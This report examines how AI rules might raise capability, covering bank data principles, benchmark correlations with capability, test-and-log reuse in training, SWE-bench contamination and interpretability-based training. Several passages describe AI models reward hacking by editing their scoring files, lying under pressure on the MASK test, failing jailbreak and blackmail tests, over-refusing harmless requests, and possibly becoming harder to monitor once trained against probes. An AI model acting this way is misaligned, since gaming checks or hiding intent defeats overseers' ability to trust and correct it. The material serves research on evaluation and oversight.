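Evidence that firms improved how they handle data is thin. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, raises the possibility of a "race to the top" among small and medium-sized firms, in which closer scrutiny leads to new privacy technology and more responsible use of data. But one of the studies it covers is based on 13 interviews with German data protection experts and a survey with 103 responses, so it can show only what experts believe happened to small firms.

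### Banks that had to trace their risk data

During the financial crisis that began in 2007, many large banks couldn't quickly add up how much they stood to lose if a particular borrower or trading partner failed. The figures were stored in separate computer systems, often in different countries and formats. In January 2013 the Basel Committee, the international body in which bank supervisors agree on common standards, published BCBS 239 to fix this. Its 11 principles for banks cover areas including governance, computer systems, and the accuracy, completeness and timeliness of risk data. The first banks had until January 2016 to comply.

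The banking principles are much closer to Article 10 than most of the GDPR is. Supervisors expect a bank to know what each figure means, who is responsible for it and, increasingly, how it got from the original transaction into the final report, which banks call *data lineage*. An engineer who traces bad labels back to one contractor is also using data lineage. The principles don't limit how much data a bank may hold or what it may do with the data.

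The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) gives supervisors' ratings of 31 of the world's most important banks as of June 2022. Only two banks complied fully with every principle, and no single principle had full compliance from all 31. In the previous review, published in 2020, no bank had complied fully. Full compliance is a demanding standard, and most banks needed only minor work on most principles. Still, progress had nearly stopped. Kutler (2026), in *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete*, reports that the average rating, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose by just 0.03 between 2019 and 2022. Stricter supervision may explain some of the stagnation, since several countries had started inspecting banks more closely.

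More recent evidence is no more encouraging. ECB Banking Supervision's average score for banks' risk data did not improve in 2025. In a June 2026 survey by the consulting firm BearingPoint, only 18% of institutions in nine European countries said they had fully implemented the principles, and 24% said they had extensive data lineage. These self-reported figures may be too high. According to the Basel Committee, some banks considered themselves fully compliant while they were still running multi-year projects to repair widespread faults in their data.

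The committee blames the slow progress on old and fragmented computer systems, manual work, and programmes that lacked money and attention from the board. Many banks also enlarged the task over time by extending the principles to other reports. Supervisors mostly sent letters or asked for independent reviews, and rarely imposed serious penalties such as requiring a bank to hold more capital or limiting its dividends. The slow progress may therefore reflect weak enforcement as well as the difficulty of documentation.

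### What the banks gained

The Basel Committee's review includes anonymous examples of banks that benefited. One bank found that its divisions had built many separate data lakes (large stores of raw data) and that some of the contents were duplicated or unused. It listed all the lakes, worked out which ones the business needed and greatly reduced the duplication. Another made a named person responsible for each type of data, so that anyone unsure what a figure meant knew whom to ask. A third can now combine individual transactions from all its subsidiaries.

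An AI developer could use any of these improvements. A company that knows what data it has and what the data mean can assemble a training set faster. But supervisors chose the examples to illustrate a range of practices, and the review gives no count of banks that spent money and gained nothing.

Surveys suggest that fewer firms get the benefits than expect them. In Deloitte's *BCBS 239 benchmark survey* (2024), which covered more than 20 banks, 68% expected the principles to help them steer the business more effectively, but only 21% had achieved this. The gap could partly be because banks hadn't finished complying. They planned about three years on average for the remaining work, though the principles were already 11 years old. Deloitte sells advice on complying with the principles, so it has little reason to understate their benefits.

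Harreis, Ho and colleagues (2017) surveyed 50 banks in 2016 for *Living with BCBS 239*. The 21 that shared their figures had budgeted an average of $174 million for risk data and technology in 2014–2016. Fewer than 40% of the banks had worked out the value of their data programme, and many of those had yet to see that value. The banks expected to benefit mainly from lower costs and more efficient use of capital, not from higher revenue. Nearly 80% of respondents were testing or already using advanced analytics such as machine learning, but large banks would probably have done so without BCBS 239.

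Ten years later, Deloitte's *BCBS 239 Benchmark Survey 2026* (2026), with answers from more than 50 banks, found that a large majority still can't say precisely what they spent on compliance, because they pay for the work out of wider budgets for data, risk and technology. This makes the additional investment almost impossible to isolate. A bank that replaces a 30-year-old computer system satisfies the supervisor and also gets a better system, and even its managers may not know how long they would have kept the old one without the rules.

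These reviews and surveys measure banks against the principles or ask for their opinions, but none compares them with similar banks that the principles don't cover. The evidence from banks is therefore weaker than the evidence on the GDPR, even though the banking principles are more relevant. It does show that a firm can work on documenting its data for a decade without finishing, and that this work doesn't automatically bring gains beyond compliance.

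### From these rules to Article 10

Article 10 probably won't reduce the amount of data firms hold as much as the GDPR did. Demirer and colleagues attribute the higher cost of data under the GDPR to several causes, including possible penalties after a breach, stricter security and the need for detailed records. Only the record-keeping closely resembles what Article 10 requires, and nobody has worked out how much of the 22% it accounts for. Article 10 may lead some firms to collect more data, because it requires training data to represent the people on whom a firm intends to use its system. A company whose past applications come almost entirely from men would have to find more applications from women or deal with the gap in some other way.

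Having to document data can still lead a firm to hold less of it. If the recruitment company uses 12 sources of data and doesn't know where three of them came from, it may well delete all three, because investigating an old source might take an engineer a month and deleting it takes a minute. Whether its model then gets worse depends on what was in them, but the company can compare the model's accuracy with and without each source before deciding. Under the GDPR, the people who refused tracking decided which data the firm lost. Article 10 should therefore harm the quality of models less than the GDPR harmed the quantity of data.

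Some of the engineering problems will be similar. *Analyzing the Impact of GDPR on Storage Systems* (2019) found that 31 of the GDPR's 99 articles directly concern how firms store data, and that some of these requirements conflict with the usual aim of fast, cheap and reliable storage. Keeping the history of every training example also takes space and processing, though a developer can often keep it outside the system that feeds data to the model, so that it doesn't slow that system down.

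Many companies will have to follow both laws. The recruitment company must document its training set under Article 10 and, because it holds personal data, must also erase an applicant's details when the GDPR entitles her to demand it. Good records make erasure easier, because the company can find every copy. The two laws can also conflict. For example, checking whether a model treats ethnic groups fairly can require information that the GDPR makes difficult to collect.

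The experience of banks is more useful as a warning that gains can take time than as an estimate of their size. A large bank may have hundreds of systems left over from old mergers, while a young AI company may have a single pipeline built by its own engineers, and documenting that should take far less than ten years. An AI company can also use better records more directly than a bank or a broker can, by retraining its model on the corrected data. The Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026) notes that the quality of AI output depends on good data, but banks are still at an early stage of using AI for their risk data.

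There is no direct evidence of Article 10's effects because no firm has had to comply with it. Some companies may have started preparing, but the official technical standards are late, so they can't be sure what will count as compliance. Companies that prepare early also probably already care about their data, so comparing them with the rest would exaggerate the rule's effect.

Evidence on Article 10 will take a while to appear even after December 2027. Only a tenth of firms expected to comply with the GDPR before it took effect, according to a survey that Demirer and colleagues cite, and the regulation's effect on storage doubled between the first year and the second. If firms respond to Article 10 at the same pace, its full effect won't be visible before the end of 2029. It may also be harder to measure. Researchers could study the GDPR from outside, using cloud bills, app stores and scans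 of websites, but usually only the company knows how accurate its recruitment model is. Unless regulators or customers test such models in the same way before and after the rule takes effect, researchers may be able to count the documents that Article 10 produces but not find out whether the models improved.

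## Statistical studies of safety tests, and the reuse of tests and logs in training

Running the same tests on models before and after a rule takes effect would show whether the models had changed, but not necessarily whether they had become safer. Scores on many safety tests rise whenever models become more capable. If a law relied on such tests, a developer could satisfy it by building a more capable model, and the official record would show an improvement in safety.

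In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used that name for passing off gains in capability as gains in safety, and devised a statistical method for finding the tests that make it possible. The models they studied are now old, but later researchers have asked the same question about newer ones.

### One capability score per model

The method starts with a table of test scores, with a row for each AI model and a column for each test. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models and 12 capability tests, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled every column to the same average and spread, so that no test would count for more just because its scores varied more.

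Next, they used *principal component analysis* to reduce the 12 columns to one capability score per model. This technique gives each test a weight and adds up each model's weighted results, choosing the weights that spread the models' totals as far apart as possible. The capability score captured 70.8% of the variance in the table, so the models differed mostly in how well they did across nearly all the tests. The large Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, while the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

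Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety test, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. The *Spearman rank correlation* (when no models tie) is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a safety test. Four of them are one place out, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100%, opposite rankings give −100%, and unrelated rankings give about zero.

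The table shows some of the results. A higher score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Good answers in conversation, as graded by an AI model | 78.7% |
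| Chatbot Arena | Answers that people prefer to another model's | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues called a correlation low if it was below 40%. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and students' maths scores on the two main American university entrance exams have a correlation of 81.5%. The 40% threshold is a convention, but it suits the sample because, with 26 unrelated models, chance alone would produce a correlation stronger than about 39%, positive or negative, roughly one time in 20. The researchers concluded that around half of the safety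 tests were closely correlated with capability.

How closely a safety property tracks capability can depend on the formula used to measure it. A model is well *calibrated* if it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence, and likewise at other confidence levels. A common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the reported probability and the truth, counted as 1 or 0. Suppose one model reports 50% confidence on every yes-or-no question and gets half of them right, while another reports 90% and gets 90% right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.09 (lower is better), because the second is more accurate. Across the chat models, accuracy had a correlation of 95.5% with Brier scores but only 20.1% with a measure of calibration error alone, so a regulator that asked for Brier scores would mostly be measuring accuracy.

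### Newer models and newer tests

A single capability score still summarises modern models well. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that one component captured 79.4% of the variance in the scores of recent frontier models. The research group Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 73% between capability tests, and 68% between tests from different categories.

Scores on many safety tests also still track capability. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and kept the 48 tests that gave usable rankings. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to rankings on capability tests than to one another. The main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

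The researchers also predicted a model's individual answers on each pair of tests, first from one ability score and then from a separate score for each test. The extra score improved the predictions about as little for an ethics test paired with a capability test as it did for two capability tests.

A model's score on BBQ, a popular test of bias, may partly reflect how well it reasons. One question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the text. A biased model might answer John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their performance on reasoning tests than with their performance on other bias tests. They add that companies often report no other measure of bias for recent commercial models. A company that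 sells recruitment software could therefore switch to a stronger model and publish a better BBQ score without treating applicants any more fairly.

A test can separate honesty from capability more easily if it doesn't confuse honesty with knowledge. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) records a model's answer when nothing is at stake, then pressures it to say something else. A model that contradicts its earlier answer has lied, whether or not that answer was true. Larger models were more accurate on this test but not more honest. In a similar comparison in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet was accurate 86% of the time and honest 69% of the time. Without extended reasoning, it was honest 74% of the time.

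Resistance to attack also depends little on capability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models' scores on a science test with how well they withstood attackers in a public competition. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* attributes only 9.7% of the variation in resistance to differences in capability, a correlation of about 0.31. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the study behind this figure, notes that o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable, but attacks on them succeeded at substantially different rates.

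AISI's experts needed ten minutes to make one leading system answer forbidden questions about biology, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. AISI attributes most of such differences between systems to how much effort developers put into their defences. A mandate could plausibly produce differential safety progress in this kind of work, because developers can't count on a larger model having stronger defences.

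But stronger defences can make a model less useful. Desai and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, a problem called *over-refusal*. A developer that improves its refusal score by making its model more cautious may have a product that fewer people want to buy.

### Agents that look safe for the wrong reasons

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied safety tests for *agents*, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over several steps. It covered up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and measured capability with two tests of knowledge. Capability had a correlation of 60% with success at ordinary retail tasks, but only 8% with resistance to jailbreaks and −44% with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. In an expanded sample of about 40 models, the correlation for jailbreaks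 rose to 34% and the one for blackmail and leaks weakened to −16%, but neither change was statistically clear.

Small samples can mislead. With seven models, Wang and colleagues saw a strong trade-off (a correlation of −64%) between recognising harmless behaviour as harmless and not completing harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was 2%.

Some of the tests also have faults unrelated to capability. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and judges whether each was unsafe. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a model that answers "unsafe" every time finds all the unsafe records and is right in 53% of its verdicts. It would score 0.69 on F1, the test's main measure, which combines these two figures as 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1). Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all of them could tell safe from unsafe to some degree.

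AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks, has the opposite weakness. It scores how much of the task the agent completed, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails looks as safe as one that refuses. A rule based only on this score could reward a developer for an incompetent agent.

### What the correlations mean for a safety rule

None of these correlations shows that working to improve a model's score on a safety test makes the model more capable, because a third factor could raise both safety scores and capability. Models with more training compute, for example, tend to do better at both mathematics and TruthfulQA. To find out whether truthfulness training improves mathematics, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on truthfulness, leave another copy alone, and give both the same mathematics test.

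The correlations show how a rule could count a capability gain as a safety gain. In an invented example, a developer's old model scores 55 on a truthfulness test and its new one scores 70, while other models as capable as the new one average 69. Only one of the 15 points is differential safety progress, because the other 14 would normally come with the extra capability. A compliance report that listed only the two scores would make the whole improvement look like the result of safety work. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety test also publish its correlation with capability, which would make such cases easier to spot.

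If a law set a minimum score on such a test, a developer could reach it by training a larger model. A frontier developer would probably have done so anyway, so the law would cause no additional investment. But the company that sells recruitment software might buy access to a stronger model to pass. The law would then have improved its product, which counts as a capability spillover even though nobody had worked on safety.

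The American state laws set no minimum scores. The frameworks they require must state when a model's capabilities become dangerous, which calls for tests more like WMDP than TruthfulQA. A more capable model looks worse on WMDP, so the developer has to respond with safeguards or decide that the danger is acceptable. The state laws are therefore hard to satisfy with capability alone. But developers choose their own tests, and a developer that wanted an encouraging trend in its published reports could add several tests on which scores rise as models become more capable.

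It also matters what a model would learn if a developer trained it on the test.

| Kind of test | How the safety score changes with capability | What training on the test would probably teach |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities, such as hacking or weapons biology | Gets much worse | The dangerous skill, and useful skills close to it |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Changes little or inconsistently | To refuse, perhaps too often |
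| Honesty under pressure | Changes little | To keep to an answer, perhaps only in similar situations |
| Knowledge of facts or ethics | Improves strongly | Facts and reasoning |

Tests of dangerous abilities are therefore the most likely to help a training team, but they are also the tests that developers have the strongest safety reason to keep from that team. Tests of refusal and honesty could improve a model's behaviour without making it much better at anything customers pay for, except that customers might trust it more.

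### How a test becomes a training task

AISI worked with Meridian Labs to develop Inspect, a free program for testing models. According to its documentation, Inspect comes with more than 200 ready-made tests. Each test has a *dataset* of problems, a *solver* that gets the model to attempt them, and a *scorer* that marks the attempts. In a typical hacking exercise, the model gets an isolated computer with a short string of text hidden on it, and the scorer checks whether the model's answer contains that string.

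*Reinforcement learning*, which developers use to train agents, needs almost the same parts. The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely. If a model tries the hacking exercise eight times and finds the string twice, the scores already show which two attempts to reinforce and which six to discourage. Prime Intellect, a company that sells training services, describes training environments and tests for agents as "basically the same thing".

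Engineers can now connect safety tests to training with little work. Hugging Face's *Evaluating agents with Inspect AI*, a guide for programmers, joins Inspect to a training system called OpenEnv. It suggests using the same environment for training and testing, and lets the training reward serve as the test score. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker Cookbook*, a toolkit for training models, also includes code for running Inspect tests. In the sunk-cost model, the complementary investment is turning a test already built for compliance into a training task, which this software makes cheap. But the expensive part of a test is its problems, and Inspect itself is free, so a law that requires testing adds little infrastructure that a firm couldn't already have had.

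*Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) used MLE-bench, a test made up of 75 machine-learning competitions, to train a small model with about 3 billion parameters. On 8 of 12 competitions, the trained model outscored much larger models that had only received instructions. However, the researchers picked competitions that the small model could already attempt, and trained it separately on each one until it stopped improving. The result shows that the test's scores work as a training signal, but it does not show that the model became better at machine learning in general.

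Broader training seems to help with new problems too. Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence* reports that the company built 2,500 office tasks with Nvidia and used them to train one of Nvidia's models. The model's score on AutomationBench, the software company Zapier's test of office work, rose from 34.0% to 57.7%. The training took about 11 hours on 128 high-end chips. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and the score comes from the public part of the test.

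Neither MLE-bench nor AutomationBench came from a safety law. The closest example from safety work is AISI's attempt to find out how good a leading model could be at hacking. Tests for dangerous abilities normally include such attempts, because poor tools can make a dangerous model look harmless. In two weeks of experiments, AISI improved the model's tools, its instructions and the way it worked through long tasks, which raised its score by nearly 10 percentage points without any retraining. To solve a quarter of the tasks, AISI's best version also needed about 13% as many tokens of text as an unoptimised version.

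A developer that did the same to comply with a law could put some of those improvements into its product. Better handling of long tasks could help an agent with ordinary programming, but a list of known attack methods would not. AISI is a public body that doesn't sell models, so its work shows that safety testing could make a firm's models more capable, not that it has.

### Turning logs into training data

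A log can become training data even if nobody wrote a test for the work it records. Suppose a company's customer-service agent handles 1,000 requests and the log records every step it took. If the agent solved the customer's problem in 700 of them, the company can keep those 700 records and train a model to imitate them. OpenEnv's tutorials include this procedure, in which programmers collect attempts, keep those that earned a high reward and train a smaller model on them.

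Agent-lightning, a training framework, automates much of the conversion of logs into training data. It records agents' actions with monitoring software that programmers already use, and turns the records into datasets for reinforcement learning or imitation learning. A company that installed such monitoring to comply with a logging rule would have most of the raw material for training.

The log still wouldn't show which records were worth imitating. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events, but the recruitment company's log wouldn't show whether the applicants its system ranked highly turned out to be good employees. Someone would have to find that out and add it. The records also contain personal data, so the GDPR limits what the company may do with them. Logs from an agent that writes software are much easier to train on, because a program can check whether the software works.

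Logs are also useful for finding faults in the training itself. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high score, including cheating. If an agent finds that it can edit the file that contains its marks, training will teach it to do so again. *ResearchGym* (2026), a set of AI research tasks, uses a second agent, built on Inspect, to read the logs afterwards and look for changes to the scoring code or suspiciously perfect results. Zapier likewise watches for agents that exploit the scoring of AutomationBench. A developer that caught such behaviour for safety reasons could repair the scorer and get a more capable model from the next training run, because the model would have to do the work to earn the reward. (Training a model against readings of its reasoning or internal workings is a different practice, with risks of its own.)

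### How a coding test leaked into training

OpenAI found a different problem by reading what GPT-5.2 wrote while solving SWE-bench Verified, a coding test of 500 real problems from open-source Python software. A model has to change the code so that it passes a hidden set of checks. In one problem, the checks required an option called "edit_only" that the instructions didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had introduced that option, and guessed that the hidden checks would test for it.

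In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns, trying different ways to bring out anything they remembered. A separate model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

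All three models had been trained on at least some of the material. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix from a short hint, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of one task and the exact code change from the problem's ID number alone.

The test's problems came from public websites that developers copy to train their models, and the solutions were on the same sites, so this could happen without a safety team handing anything over. The test also had a safety purpose, because OpenAI tracks progress in autonomous software engineering under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge when models become dangerous.

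This kind of leak produces little capability spillover. A model that remembers one software repair gets a higher score, but it can't do much else with the memory. Training on thousands of varied tasks can teach a general skill, whereas a leaked answer mostly makes the test a less accurate measure of ability. Scores recently rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI found evidence that models did better on problems they had seen, but didn't estimate how much of the rise came from this.

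The effect on safety depends on which test leaks into the training data. If answers to a test of dangerous abilities leak, the model looks more dangerous than it is, and the developer may add unnecessary safeguards. A leaked refusal test is worse, because the model may learn to refuse exactly those requests but still answer them when they are reworded, which makes it look safer than it is.

Faulty scoring can also hide a danger. OpenAI examined 138 of the problems that an earlier model, o3, had often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many of the checks rejected correct solutions, so the model was probably better at programming than its score suggested. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited it and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. The company warned that flawed tests can misrepresent *safety cases*, developers' arguments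 that a model is safe enough to release.

### Keeping tests away from the training team

OpenAI recommends putting tests behind a password and filtering training data strictly for *canary strings*, which are unique pieces of text that test makers put in their files so that developers can find and remove those files. It also pays for private tests such as GDPval, for which professionals write tasks in private and trained reviewers mark the answers. In its guide, Hugging Face tells programmers to test a trained model on problems they held back from training. OpenAI's audit suggests that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all failed to keep SWE-bench Verified completely out of their training data, but that doesn't show how they handle private safety tests, which are much easier to protect.

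Keeping test problems out of training limits how much they can add to a model's capabilities. A developer can't train a model on a problem and then rely on the same problem to measure what the model can do. The developer can still reuse the software that runs and scores the test, or write similar problems for training, though training on similar problems also makes the original test less informative. If a model has practised on 2,500 similar hacking exercises, a good result on the official ones may be weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar system.

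Outside evaluators could reduce the spillover further. The European Code of Practice calls for independent evaluators to test most new frontier models. If these evaluators use their own test problems and keep them private, the developer's training team gets only the results. The team may learn, for example, that its model is weak at a certain kind of hacking, but it would have to build its own exercises to improve the model.

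## Experiments that use interpretability tools to improve models

A developer that knows only a model's test scores has to guess why the model failed. Interpretability tools can sometimes show the cause, which lets the developer fix it. Interpretability may also be the area where a capability gain is most likely to reduce safety.

Many of the experiments use a *probe*, a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. Suppose researchers want to know when a model is cheating at a programming task. They record its activations on examples of cheating and of honest work, and average each group. Real models have thousands of activations, but with just two, the averages might be (3, 1) for cheating and (1, 1) for honest work. Subtracting gives the probe's weights, (2, 0), so only the first activation affects the score. The probe multiplies each new pair of activations by these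 weights and adds the results. The cheating average scores 6 and the honest average scores 2, so the threshold is set halfway between them, at 4. A new pair of (2.8, 5) scores 5.6, so the probe flags it as cheating.

In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, describes a signal it found by subtracting averages like this. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly. Goodfire defines it broadly, including copying a solution from memory, and reports it in 50% to 96% of attempts by three leading open models on three tests for agents. The probes caught cases that an AI model missed when it read the agents' written reasoning.

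A developer could use such a probe only for inspection. If the probe often fires on one training task, the task may be broken or impossible, and engineers can repair it before training continues. This would improve capability in the same way as repairing a faulty scorer. Goodfire proposes this but is still researching how well it works. Alternatively, the developer could use the probe's score in training.

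### Goodfire's "intentional design"

*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a February 2026 essay by Goodfire co-founder Thomas McGrath, sets out a programme for using interpretability to control what a model learns from each training example. In McGrath's illustration, a model trained on maths solutions written in pirate slang gets better at maths but also starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire wants engineers to be able to keep the maths skill and discard the slang.

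The obvious method is to find the direction in the activations that corresponds to pirate slang and block any change along it. According to McGrath, this fails because the examples still reward pirate slang, so the model finds another way to produce it. Goodfire therefore looks for methods that don't push against what the data teach, a principle it calls "not fighting backprop". (Backpropagation is the procedure that works out how to adjust each weight.)

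McGrath expects such methods to make training more efficient as well as safer, and compares the change to moving from selective breeding to genetic engineering. He gives no measured speed-up, and says that current techniques can shape only relatively simple behaviour. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the idea. Its *Our Series B* describes a "model design environment" that the company uses with customers, partly to build training pipelines. SiliconANGLE (2026) names the healthcare start-up Prima Mente as one of the first customers.

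### Paying a model to correct itself

The best-documented experiment in the programme concerns *hallucinations*, false statements that models present as fact. Training a model to avoid them is expensive because someone has to check every claim. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes could do the checking. The researchers, who all work at Goodfire, used Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google, and about 20,000 questions on subjects such as law, biology and history.

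A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the factual claims in Gemma's answers and checked them with web search. The researchers used the results to train one probe to find claims and another to estimate how likely each claim was to be false. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes scored the retractions and corrections. The reward for reinforcement learning combined these scores with checks that the text was readable and on topic.

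If the probes had graded Gemma's corrections using the activations of the model being trained, Gemma could have learned to raise its reward by changing those activations while still writing the same bad corrections. To prevent this, the researchers ran each correction through a frozen copy of the original Gemma and applied the probes there. Because training could not change the copy, Gemma could raise its reward only by writing something different, though it might still have found wording that the probes wrongly scored highly.

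Hallucinations fell by 58%, but most of that came from running the probes while the model was in use.

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
| Corrections appear inside the answer as Gemma writes it, and the rest of the answer becomes more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions deal with the false claims themselves | 13 |

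The full 58% reduction also required Gemma to write 32 versions of each correction so that the probes could select the best. The original Gemma achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the probes and its corrections in the answer but no extra training. About half of the benefit therefore didn't require training on a probe. The system caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and Gemma mishandled 42% of the ones it caught.

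Gemma's other abilities barely changed. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and its score on school maths problems rose from 72.3 to 73.0. It made as many factual claims per answer as before, so it had not just become vaguer. A more truthful model is easier to sell, so this is a capability gain in the broad sense, but the experiment doesn't show that Gemma became better at solving problems.

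The cost figures may matter more for capability. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps of training cost about $3,818, and Prasad and colleagues estimate that having Gemini check everything would have cost about $344,064. Developers struggle to train models on work that a program can't grade, so a probe that grades it for about a ninetieth of the price could help with much more than hallucinations. The researchers mention shorter code and less flattery as possible next targets. However, Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and judged the final results, so some of its mistakes could have affected both. The researchers checked samples by hand to limit this.

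### Deleting what a model has memorised

Goodfire researchers had already tried changing a finished model without further training. Language models can recite long passages of their training data, which creates copyright and privacy problems. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed much of this ability from OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the non-profit institute Ai2.

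The researchers looked for parts of the weights that few texts depend on. To find them, they estimated *curvature*, which is how sharply the average error across many texts rises when the weights move in a given direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small change to the weights raises the model's error on one memorized poem by 5 and leaves 9,999 other texts unaffected. The average error rises by only 0.0005. A change to something every text relies on, such as grammar, might raise the error on each text by 0.1, which raises the average by 0.1, 200 times as much. The researchers then deleted the components with the lowest curvature from three of the model's layers.

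| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Maths that relies on arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Answering questions from a text supplied with them | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

Some reasoning scores rose slightly, which would interest anyone who hopes to build a smaller model that reasons well without memorizing much. But the edited model became unreliable at arithmetic and worse at predicting ordinary text. In one problem about flocks of sheep, it wrote out the same steps as the original model, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Goodfire's explainer, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, says that the method is not yet mature and can be heavy-handed.

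The edit worked better on an image classifier that the researchers had trained with 10% random labels. The classifier reproduced 81.6% of these false labels before the edit and 3.5% after it, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67% to 71.7%. A classifier trained on clean labels reached 77.2%, so the edit recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the random labels.

An edit of this kind might help the company that ranks job applicants reduce the damage from the batch of data its careless contractor mislabelled, even if nobody could trace the batch. It would probably not help if the contractor had consistently marked down applicants who took parental leave, because the model would have learned a general rule rather than a set of isolated errors, and the company would still need its records in that case.

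### Earlier model designs and recent repairs

Interpretability research influenced model design before anyone sold interpretability tools. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described *induction heads*, parts of a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy what followed it. If a text mentions "Maria Lopez" and later says "Maria", an induction head helps the model predict "Lopez". Other researchers were looking for alternatives to the transformer, the standard design, whose attention mechanism requires a lot of computation on long texts. The H3 paper, published in December 2022, tested existing alternatives on small artificial exercises that required this kind of copying, found that they did badly, and introduced a layer that could do it. The Hyena and Mamba papers used similar exercises in 2023.

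None of these designs replaced the transformer. Mamba layers are now used mainly in hybrids, such as AI21's Jamba and some of Nvidia's Nemotron models, which combine them with ordinary attention. It's hard to say how much interpretability contributed to this progress. The finding about induction heads helped the designers see what their models lacked, but the mathematics of the new layers came largely from control theory and signal processing, and researchers were already using tasks that involve recalling paired items before the finding.

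In September 2026, Ai2 described how Goodfire had investigated a training stage of Olmo 3, a later Ai2 model, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This stage improved the model's general capabilities but also made it more willing to comply with harmful requests, for example when the user presented them as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the problem to pairs in which the "better" answer complied and the "worse" one did not. It then tested targeted changes meant to restore the refusals without losing the other gains. Its method also predicted changes in behavior that nobody had thought to test for, including a greater willingness to write stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

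This is close to what the engineer did in the invented recruitment case, and it depended on the same kind of records. Ai2 publishes its training examples, training recipes and intermediate versions of its models, so Goodfire could trace a change in behaviour to individual examples. An interpretability tool is more useful to a developer that has such records, so it is a plausible complementary investment for a firm that has already had to document its data.

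There is much less public evidence about frontier models. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, an essay by a Google DeepMind researcher, notes that Anthropic only recently began to mention interpretability in the reports it publishes with new models, and describes those uses as experimental. The author thinks developers are unlikely to train frontier models on their internals soon, because doing so would complicate highly optimised systems in which failures are very expensive.

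### Does training on a probe ruin it?

Critics accept that interpretability can improve models, but they object to training on a tool that inspectors may later need. A developer that trains a model only on its behaviour can still look for bad intentions in its written reasoning. If the developer trains on the reasoning too, it can still check the activations. Once it trains on the activations, finding no bad intentions there could mean either that the model has improved or that it has become harder to read. Some people call such training "the most forbidden technique", after thezvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a newsletter post about experiments at OpenAI.

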